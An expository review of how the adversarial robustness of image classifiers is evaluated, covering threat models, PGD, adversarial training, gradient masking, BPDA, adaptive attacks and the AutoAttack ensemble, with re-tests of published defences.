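# Methods for Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Models, and Why Evaluations Disagree

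## What a robustness test measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". A classifier can label nearly every ordinary test picture correctly and still get almost all of them wrong after an attacker changes each one in a way a person would hardly notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, which are models, training methods or added components intended to resist such changes. Robustness evaluations are meant to establish which defences work, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence are soon shown to have evaluated it incorrectly.

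An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would give it a chosen wrong label. For comparison, they added random noise to pictures of handwritten digits until a person could barely read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to 0%. The harmful changes sit in small pockets that random sampling rarely hits, so an evaluator has to search for them. Running more random tests does not help much. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

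### The threat model

An attacker with no limits can always change a model's output, for example by replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Every evaluation therefore needs a threat model, which states what changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows about the model and how much effort the attacker may use. The evaluation must also specify the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label. Sometimes only one kind of error matters, such as a malware detector classifying a malicious program as harmless.

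For images, the usual limit on an attacker is a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. A norm measures the size of a change, and the four common ones belong to the ℓp family. Suppose an attacker raises one pixel of a four-pixel image by 0.1, lowers another by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.1. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, about 0.14. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.2, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of pixels changed, 2. A common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in ℓ∞, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of the 255 steps on its scale.

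Researchers use these limits for convenience. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp budgets match real threats poorly, since a real attacker has no reason to respect them. They argue that the budgets are still useful because they are precise enough to test, and because a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker. A precise budget also makes it clear which attacks would refute a claim of robustness. If a defence is said to withstand ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that exceeds 1.5 in ℓ2 does not refute that claim, even if it stays within some ℓ∞ limit, though it may still be informative.

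The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box attacks, which use the model's internals, including its gradients, and black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) adds a gray-box range in between, where the attacker might know a model's architecture but not its parameters. Few real attackers have full access, but evaluators assume it because they want to test the worst case. They also do so because resistance to an attacker who knows everything implies resistance to one who knows less, but not vice versa.

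### Robust accuracy and the upper bound

With the threat model fixed, there is a definite quantity to measure. For a model f and N test inputs x₁, …, x_N with correct labels y₁, …, y_N, the true robust accuracy is

Robust accuracy, R(ε), is the fraction of N test inputs that a model f classifies correctly under every allowed change. An input xᵢ with correct label yᵢ counts only if f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

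Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which no allowed change causes an error. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives an equivalent definition in terms of distance, where an input's distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the model err on it. Robust accuracy is then the share of inputs whose distance is larger than ε, the largest change allowed. An input that the model gets wrong without any change has distance zero and counts as a failure.

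Attack success rate is easy to confuse with robust accuracy. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give the usual definitions for classifiers. Robust accuracy is a share of the whole test set, while attack success rate is a share of only the inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies 870 of 1,000 pictures correctly and an attack flips 420 of those, robust accuracy is 450/1,000, or 45%, and attack success rate is 420/870, or about 48%. The two don't add up to 100% because they have different denominators.

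Nobody can test "every allowed change" by trying them all. A picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, which can be changed in too many combinations. An evaluator instead runs an attack, which is a search for one change that makes the model mislabel the picture, and counts the inputs on which the search fails. A successful attack is conclusive, since anyone can feed the altered picture to the model and see the wrong label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, explains that when an attack fails, the model may be robust at that point, or the search may have missed a better change.

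The inputs an attack breaks are always a subset of the inputs that can be broken, so the robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on the true value. A stronger attack can lower the measured accuracy toward the true value, but not below it.

Measured robust accuracy can be far higher than true robust accuracy. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier paper that used only a weak, one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. But an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The model must give that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes its true robust accuracy could be no higher than 10%.

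### A case with an exact answer

A linear classifier's true robustness takes one line of arithmetic to calculate, so errors in an attack's estimate are easy to see. Let f(x) = w·x + b, with w = (3, −1) and b = 0. The classifier answers "positive" when f(x) is above zero and "negative" when it is below. The input x = (0.5, 0.3), whose correct label is positive, scores 3 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may move both coordinates by up to ε. To lower the score as fast as possible, the attacker reduces the first coordinate, which has a positive weight, and raises the second, which has a negative one. Each unit of ε then takes 3 + 1 = 4 off the score. That 4 is ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary is

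|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁ = 1.2 / 4 = 0.3.

The altered point (0.2, 0.6) scores zero, and no smaller ℓ∞ change can reach zero, because neither coordinate can contribute more than ε times its weight. The choice of norm matters even here. The smallest ℓ2 change that reaches zero is 1.2/√10, or about 0.38, so an attacker with a budget of 0.35 can reach it under ℓ∞ but not under ℓ2.

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.35, the point is not robust, because moving both coordinates by the full 0.35 gives (0.15, 0.65), which scores −0.2. But an attack that takes 20 steps of 0.01 in exactly the right direction moves each coordinate by only 0.2 and stops at a score of 0.4. The label has not changed, so the evaluator records the point as robust. The evaluator can't tell from this result that 11 more steps would have crossed the boundary.

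Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why adversarial examples exist. In a linear model with many inputs, tiny changes to thousands of pixels can add up to a large change in the score. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

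### Projected gradient descent

Neural networks are not linear, so the best direction changes from place to place and the attack has to keep recomputing it. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss L, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label y, and it uses the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

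x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) ).

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, which the attack does not change. The sign function keeps only the direction in which each pixel should move, and the step size α sets how far every pixel moves. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the projection Π returns it to the edge of the allowed range. A single step with α = ε is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is exact for the linear classifier above but often poor for a deep network.

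The step size and the number of steps determine how far the search can go. Some of the tests in the revised text of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* use 100 steps of 2.5 × ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε, which is enough to cross the 2ε width of the allowed region. Larger steps are not always more reliable, since they can jump back and forth over the best point. Croce and Hein (2020) note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that a fixed step size does not guarantee convergence even on well-behaved problems, and that the loss often levels off after a few iterations, so a high step count is weak evidence of a strong attack.

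Random restarts are the other safeguard. The attack is run from several random points inside the allowed region and counts as successful if any run succeeds. In the linear example with ε = 0.35, the attack that was too short to succeed from the original point succeeds from about one random start in five, because some starts are already close to the boundary. Twenty restarts would find the error about 99% of the time. Guessing changes at random does far worse, because only about 1.4% of the allowed changes flip the label.

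On real networks these settings shift the reported figure by several points. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. They measured a robust accuracy of 93.2% with 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. They still conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD, because the final loss values clustered tightly after 100,000 restarts on each of several images.

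That conjecture has not held up as a reason to trust a PGD result. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, on a CIFAR-10 model from Mądry's group and measured a robust accuracy of 44.04%, compared with the reported 47.04%. Mądry's group itself found a worse failure on its MNIST network. PGD found almost no ℓ2 adversarial examples, even with very large budgets, but an attack that doesn't use gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. The cause was probably gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't help the attacker find them.

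For small networks, it is possible to measure exactly how much PGD misses. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) expressed the question of whether any allowed change causes an error as a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables, which a solver can answer definitively given enough time. For several MNIST networks, they got a definite answer on every test image. On a network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 and tested at that budget, PGD found errors on 4.11% of images, while the true figure was 4.38%. On a separate network of the same design, trained and tested at a budget of 0.4, PGD found errors on 39.22% of images, against a true 48.98%, so PGD alone would have overstated robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. The misses were most common on images whose nearest adversarial example lay just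 inside the budget, like the point in the linear example.

### Adversarial training

PGD is also the core of adversarial training, the most successful family of defences, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated during training. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a nested problem of choosing the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the training data, of the largest loss L(θ, x + δ, y) that any allowed δ can cause. The inner step is an attack that uses PGD to search for changes to each batch of training images that raise the current model's loss. The outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those altered images, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, this raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

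How well adversarial training works depends on the attack used to generate the training examples. The same researchers trained another copy of the CIFAR-10 network against the one-step fast gradient sign method. This copy scored 95.1% against that attack and 0.0% against PGD. Both scores are valid upper bounds on the same model's robust accuracy, but only the PGD score is useful.

### Upper bounds, lower bounds and estimates

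Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a lower bound requires proofs. A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's output. The share of inputs that are both correctly classified and certified cannot exceed the true robust accuracy, but it can be far lower, because an input without a certificate may still be robust. The two bounds are sometimes close, as for an MNIST model that Croce and Hein tested, where proofs gave a lower bound of 93.32% and attacks gave an upper bound of 93.96%. They can also be too far apart to be of much use. For one text classifier in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), where the attacker substitutes words, they show only that robust accuracy is between 0% and about 50%. A third kind of result is an estimate computed from properties of the model, without an attack or a proof. It comes with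 no guarantee and may be too high or too low.

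## Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Gradient masking is one of the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later turns out not to be, and it probably caused PGD's failure on the MNIST network from Mądry's group. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes a masked model as one without useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives a more specific description, in which the gradient at an input does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. A gradient can therefore exist and be calculated correctly but still be useless to the attacker.

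Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and they found three forms. Shattered gradients come from steps that have no usable derivative, such as rounding, or from numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from randomness. For example, a defence that randomly resizes each image produces a different gradient every time, so attackers have to average over many samples. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running a network in a loop to clean up the image. Each pass multiplies the gradient by another factor, so if each pass halves it, 50 passes leave about 10⁻¹⁵ of it. *Imbalanced gradients* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) described a fourth form, in which one term of the attacker's loss dominates another. Masking can also arise without anyone designing for it, as in some training runs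 of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training.

### From defensive distillation to the 2018 re-tests

An early case of gradient masking was defensive distillation, which trains a network to imitate the softened class probabilities of another network. The trained network's logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities, are very far apart. If the correct class's logit is 200 above all the others, each wrong class has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The correct class then gets a probability of exactly 1, so the usual loss, −log 1, and its gradient are both zero.

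Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes one simple method, which is to divide all the logits by a large constant. Dividing by 100, for example, shrinks a gap of 200 between logits to 2. The logits stay in the same order, so the predictions don't change, but the gradient is no longer zero. Distillation had hidden the adversarial examples from the attack but had not removed them.

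To see how common the problem was, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner then examined the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially, within the threat models the designers had set. The other two defences, whose claims survived, were both forms of adversarial training.

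One of the broken defences was thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it reportedly reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Accuracy fell to 30% in the re-test, well below the 47% that the same researchers measured for ordinary adversarial training. The combination did worse because the model had trained against a weak attack.

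### Attacking a defence that rounds pixel values

Shattered gradients required a new technique, which Athalye and colleagues named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Bit-depth reduction is a good defence to try it on. It rounds each pixel to one of a few allowed values before classification, to try to remove small adversarial changes.

Write the defended model as f(g(x)), where g rounds the image and f classifies it. The graph of g is a staircase, flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole model is zero too, and PGD never moves. BPDA uses the real defence to compute the output and a smooth stand-in to compute the gradient:

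1. Round the current image, classify the rounded image and compute the loss, exactly as the defended model would.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the rounded image. The classifier itself is differentiable, so this works normally.
3. Treat the rounding step as if its derivative were 1, since g(x) ≈ x, and use the gradient from step 2 as the gradient for the unrounded image.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step on the unrounded image, project it back into the budget, and repeat.

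In symbols, the attack replaces ∇ₓ f(g(x)) with the gradient of f evaluated at the point g(x).

The linear classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − x₂, with the input (0.5, 0.3) and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.35, illustrates this. The defence rounds each coordinate to the nearest eighth, so the input becomes (0.5, 0.25) and scores 1.25, which is positive and correct. The defended classifier's true gradient is zero, but BPDA uses the original classifier's gradient, (3, −1), so it lowers the first coordinate and raises the second. With steps of 0.05, the defended score goes from 1.25 to 1.125, 0.75, 0.625, 0.25, 0.25, 0.125 and finally −0.25. The label flips on the seventh step, at (0.15, 0.65), which the defence rounds to (0.125, 0.625). The fifth step leaves the score unchanged but still contributes, because the attack keeps the unrounded point and small moves add up until they cross a rounding threshold.

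When a step in the defence is not close to the identity, the attacker looks for another differentiable function that resembles it. The attacker should use this function only to calculate gradients. When Athalye and colleagues also used it to compute the output, the attack became many times weaker on one defence and useless on another. The approximate gradients are slightly wrong at every iteration, so BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

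One of the ICLR papers tested rounding and four other image transformations as defences on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The strongest kept accuracy above 60% in the original tests. The re-test used BPDA, with averaging where the transformation was random. This attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen wrong label every time.

### Warning signs, and a form of masking that shows none of them

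Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is running into masked gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

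None of these should happen if the white-box attack is working. One of them appeared in the original results for thermometer encoding, where adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.

The list leaves out imbalanced gradients. Many attacks try to raise the margin loss, z_max − z_y, where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_max is the highest logit among the wrong classes. The attack succeeds once this loss is above zero. Ma and colleagues give an example with a single input value, starting at 0, that the attacker may move by up to 2 in either direction. Near the start, moving right lowers the correct class's logit steeply and the wrong class's logit slightly. The steeper change determines the direction, so the attack moves right and ends at +2, where the model still classifies the input correctly. The adversarial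 example is at −2, and the attack would have found it by trying to raise only the wrong class's logit.

Their margin decomposition attack therefore splits the loss. For the first 20 steps, it uses only one term, alternating between restarts that raise the best wrong class's score and restarts that lower the correct class's score. For the remaining 80 steps, it uses the full margin loss. On a CIFAR-10 model trained with adversarial interpolation, PGD measured a robust accuracy of 73.05%, and margin decomposition measured 45.07%. In a test on 1,000 images, running PGD with 100 restarts of 400 steps each lowered its figure only from 72.48% to 71.64%. That model and three others with strongly imbalanced gradients showed none of the five warning signs.

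Ma and colleagues trace much of the problem to label smoothing, which trains the model to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. This makes the wrong classes' scores similar and leaves the attacker little gradient to follow. Adding label smoothing to a model with no other defence raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 7.87%, but the margin decomposition attack still reduced it to 0.06%.

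Ma and colleagues also report that their method beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences. Talluri (2026) repeats the figure in *AUTO-ART*, a proposal for an automated testing framework, and credits it to the margin decomposition attack. But the method compared with AutoAttack was an ensemble that keeps two of AutoAttack's components and replaces the other two with versions of margin decomposition. The printed accuracies show 15 wins, not 16, the largest by 0.40 percentage points. On the adversarial interpolation model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 36.46%, while margin decomposition alone reduced it only to 45.07%. Imbalanced gradients are a serious problem for an evaluation that relies only on PGD, but they made little difference to AutoAttack on these models. The advantage over AutoAttack was somewhat larger on one ImageNet model, where margin decomposition alone reduced accuracy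 to 40.26% and AutoAttack reduced it to 41.78%.

### Thirteen defences in 2020

Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one constructed after a defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat model. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences whose proposers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. To examine whether these better evaluations had produced better defences, they selected thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, covering a range of ideas. Most had been tested with adaptive attacks, although according to the case studies three had not. Tramèr and colleagues designed attacks that substantially lowered the accuracy or detection rate of all thirteen.

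| Defence | Why the original test failed | Reported robust accuracy | Re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (2018) | Shattered gradients | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend (2018) | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training (2020) | Shattered gradients | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes (2020) | Numerical instability | 57% | under 5% |
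| Ensemble diversity (2020) | Attack stopped too early | 48.4% | 0% |

All five rows are for CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ budget was about 8/255, except for ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01. The years are those of the re-tests.

The k-Winners-Take-All defence is designed to shatter gradients. In each layer, it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input switches different neurons on and makes the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Averaging smoothed out the jumps and revealed the overall slope, and the attack reduced accuracy almost to zero.

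Ensemble diversity, which trains several models to make different predictions for the incorrect classes, showed no sign of gradient masking. The original attack was too weak because it took only ten small steps. Making the steps three times as large lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and taking 250 of these larger steps lowered it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original, succeeded on the remaining images.

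An attack is adaptive only for the defence it was designed for, and a common mistake was to reuse one on a different defence. One defence classifies an image by checking which of several fixed target points its internal features are closest to. It produced widely separated logits, much as distillation does, so Tramèr and colleagues tried dividing them by a constant, as earlier attacks on distillation had done. Accuracy fell only from 24% to 18%. A new loss that pushed the features directly towards a wrong target brought accuracy below 0.5%.

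### Why adaptive attacks became the reference test

The argument for requiring an adaptive attack has four premises:

1. A claim of robustness covers every attacker the threat model allows. In a white-box threat model, that includes one who knows exactly how the defence works.
2. A failed attack supports the claim only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a weak defence.
3. Every attack makes assumptions about its target, such as informative gradients, stable outputs, or a loss that rises as the model gets closer to an error. A defence can violate these assumptions without removing any adversarial examples.
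4. Different defences violate different assumptions, so no attack chosen in advance will meet the second premise for all of them.

A failed attack is therefore good evidence of robustness only if someone has adapted the attack to the defence. The first two premises follow from what a robustness claim means, and the rounding example establishes the third. The fourth is empirical, and its support is strong but uneven. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen defences they tested. The support is weaker for ordinary adversarial training. The 20 models on which Ma's ensemble and AutoAttack nearly agreed all used some form of it, which suggests that a good fixed ensemble leaves fewer weaknesses in such models for an adaptive attack to find. This isn't conclusive, because Ma's ensemble was also the same for every model.

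The conclusion applies only to failed attacks, since even a fixed attack is conclusive if it succeeds within the budget. An adaptive attack also does not guarantee a good test, as most of the thirteen defences show.

The result of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker's skill as well as on the model, which makes rankings of defences unreliable. If one defence keeps 40% accuracy and another 30%, each under its own adaptive attack, the second may have had a better attacker. The designers of a defence know it best but have the least incentive to break it.

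The attacker's skill matters less for judging a single defence, because a weak attack can only leave the upper bound on robust accuracy too high, and a stronger attack can correct it later. Designing adaptive attacks also requires less invention than it used to. Tramèr and colleagues built all their attacks from known techniques and attributed the failures of the original evaluations to their methodology. They still held that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

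### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence shows how much a fixed ensemble of attacks can miss. "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, gives a classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added, and combines predictions from several of the classifier's internal layers using a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts the highest scores, then takes the third-highest resulting score for each class across the layers, so that no single layer can decide the result.

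Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its released code and attacked it on 100 test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They lowered the measured accuracy in stages:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
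| With more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Among the stages after AutoAttack, the largest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from a change that only someone who had studied the defence would make. CrossMax masked the gradients, so the attackers replaced it with a plain average in a copy of the defence, generated adversarial examples on that copy, and used them against the original. These results are for models without adversarial training. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported higher accuracy for larger models that they had not released, some of them with adversarial training.

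A simple check would have shown that the original evaluation was unreliable. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the model's last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. The attack found an adversarial example in only 60% of these tests, so its failures against the real defence were weak evidence of robustness.

Their paper combines the work of two teams who attacked the defence independently. One measured robust accuracy of 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 13.8% on CIFAR-100, and the other measured 13.8% and 15.9%. The difference is about the size of the variation between repeated runs, and both teams' results were roughly 50 points below AutoAttack's on CIFAR-10, so the disagreement is weak evidence for critics who say adaptive attacks lack reproducibility. Each result is also an upper bound on robust accuracy, so both can be correct.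 Counting an image as robust only if it withstood both attacks gave 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and 13.6% on CIFAR-100.

A bug is a more serious problem, because it can make the measured accuracy too low. The first version of one team's paper used changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. The attack ran in several stages, and the code measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Fort found the error. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images to disk and used a separate program to test them against the original defence. Anyone with the saved images can check the size of the changes and the model's answers without trusting the attack code.

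### When to stop

No number of failed attacks proves that the next one will fail, so an evaluator has to decide when to stop. Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence that trains a separate detector for each class and rejects an image if the detector for the predicted class is not confident enough. The designers' own attack also targeted detectors that did not affect the outcome. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, which lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images. They gave four reasons for stopping there. The defence was simple and had no obvious source of masking. The attack was also simple, which left less room for mistakes. Doubling the steps to 200 and using ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Finally, an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget turned images into recognisable pictures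 of the target class, as happens with models known to be robust.

Two of these reasons are weaker than they seemed in 2020. "Ensemble everything everywhere" also produced recognisable pictures, which was part of the argument for its robustness, but attacks still reduced its accuracy to 11%. More steps and restarts barely changed the adversarial interpolation model's accuracy under PGD, but a different loss lowered it by more than 25 points. When accuracy stops falling, it therefore shows that one kind of attack has reached its limit, and an evaluator needs to try a substantially different kind before stopping.

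## Fixed attack ensembles

A fixed attack ensemble is a set of attacks that an evaluator runs with the same settings on every model. Adaptive attacks require the evaluator to invent several substantially different attacks, and the results depend on the evaluator's skill. A fixed ensemble is meant to avoid both problems, but its attacks are not designed for the particular defence being tested. The best-known ensemble is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020.

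### Counting the worst case

An image counts as robust under an ensemble only if every attack in the ensemble fails on it. Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly. Attack A fools it on 30 of them, attack B fools it on 30, and 10 images are in both groups. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, so their average is also 70%. But together they fool the model on 30 + 30 − 10 = 50 images, so the robust accuracy under the pair is 50%. This is the right figure to report because one successful attack is enough to show that the model is not robust on an image.

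Adding an attack can never raise the measured accuracy, and how much it lowers it depends on how many images it fools the model on that the other attacks don't. If B had fooled the model on the same 30 images as A, adding it would not have changed the accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested, accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under all four attacks in AutoAttack together.

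To save time, AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. This doesn't change the final count of broken images.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, or APGD, which is PGD with an automatic rule for the step size. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed region. Each move combines three quarters of the step that the gradient suggests with one quarter of the previous move, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly. In a run of 100 iterations, the rule reviews progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these is true:

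- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The last review left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for the step size to stay at 2ε. Whenever the rule halves the step size, the search also returns to the best point found so far. The attack therefore explores the whole region first, then searches finely around the most promising point.

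Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD lowered accuracy more than the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions showed signs of gradient masking. On these, PGD did best with a very large fixed step, which makes it behave more like a random search.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, is the loss whose gradient vanished under defensive distillation. Croce and Hein designed an alternative, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR):

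DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_{π1} − z_{π3}).

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z_{π1} and z_{π3} are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. The numerator is the difference between the correct class's logit and the largest wrong-class logit, and the denominator adjusts for the scale of the logits.

If a four-class model outputs logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. If an attack raised the second logit to 5, the loss would be 0. A positive loss means the model has misclassified the input.

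Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the predictions or DLR, since −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) is still −0.5, but it does change cross-entropy. With the original logits, the correct class has a probability of about 0.86, which leaves a useful gradient. With the larger ones, the correct class leads by 200, as in the distillation example, and the gradient vanishes.

On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% accuracy before any attack, APGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while a version with DLR lowered it to 41.16%. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR in APGD lowered average accuracy over the 43 models from 54.00% to 48.53%. By comparison, the best fixed-step version of PGD averaged 54.84% with cross-entropy, less than one point above APGD. DLR was also more reliable than the margin loss, which depends on the scale of the logits. On individual models, the margin loss did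 up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which tries to produce one particular wrong class t at a time. Replacing only the closest rival's logit with z_t would cause a problem when t has the third-largest logit. In the example, the loss would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1 for any logits in the same order, so the gradient would be zero. Croce and Hein therefore replaced the third-largest logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth. The loss is then −(5 − 1)/(5 − 0.5), or about −0.89, and can change with the logits.

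The third attack, FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), looks for the smallest change that causes an error, instead of the most damaging change within the budget. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it, using the same kind of calculation that gave 0.3 for the linear classifier. It succeeds if the change it finds is within ε. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, so a flattened cross-entropy loss does not affect it.

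The fourth attack, Square Attack, is black-box. It changes randomly placed squares of the image and keeps a change if it moves the model's scores closer to a misclassification. It doesn't use or estimate gradients, so it can succeed where gradient masking makes the other three attacks fail.

The first version of AutoAttack used untargeted forms of both APGD attacks and FAB, with five restarts each, plus Square Attack. The standard version, in use since August 2020, runs APGD with cross-entropy once. It targets both FAB and APGD with DLR at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet, targeting made the DLR attack stronger on 35 of 36 models, by as much as 12.48 points. Targeting also made FAB practical on datasets with many classes, because the untargeted form needs gradients for every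 class at every step. A full run takes up to 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 black-box queries per image.

### Re-testing published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers and compared the results with the published figures. Of the 49 deterministic models, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8 of those. The paper's introduction gives two exceptions instead of one, apparently because that count came from the first version of AutoAttack.

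For the one real exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one. The model's designers had tested it with an attack that needed much more computation, a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

Testing the randomised defences required a modified AutoAttack, which left out FAB on some models and averaged results over repeated runs. The nine tests covered six models, three of them at two perturbation budgets. Accuracy was lower than reported in all nine tests, and by more than 10 percentage points in seven.

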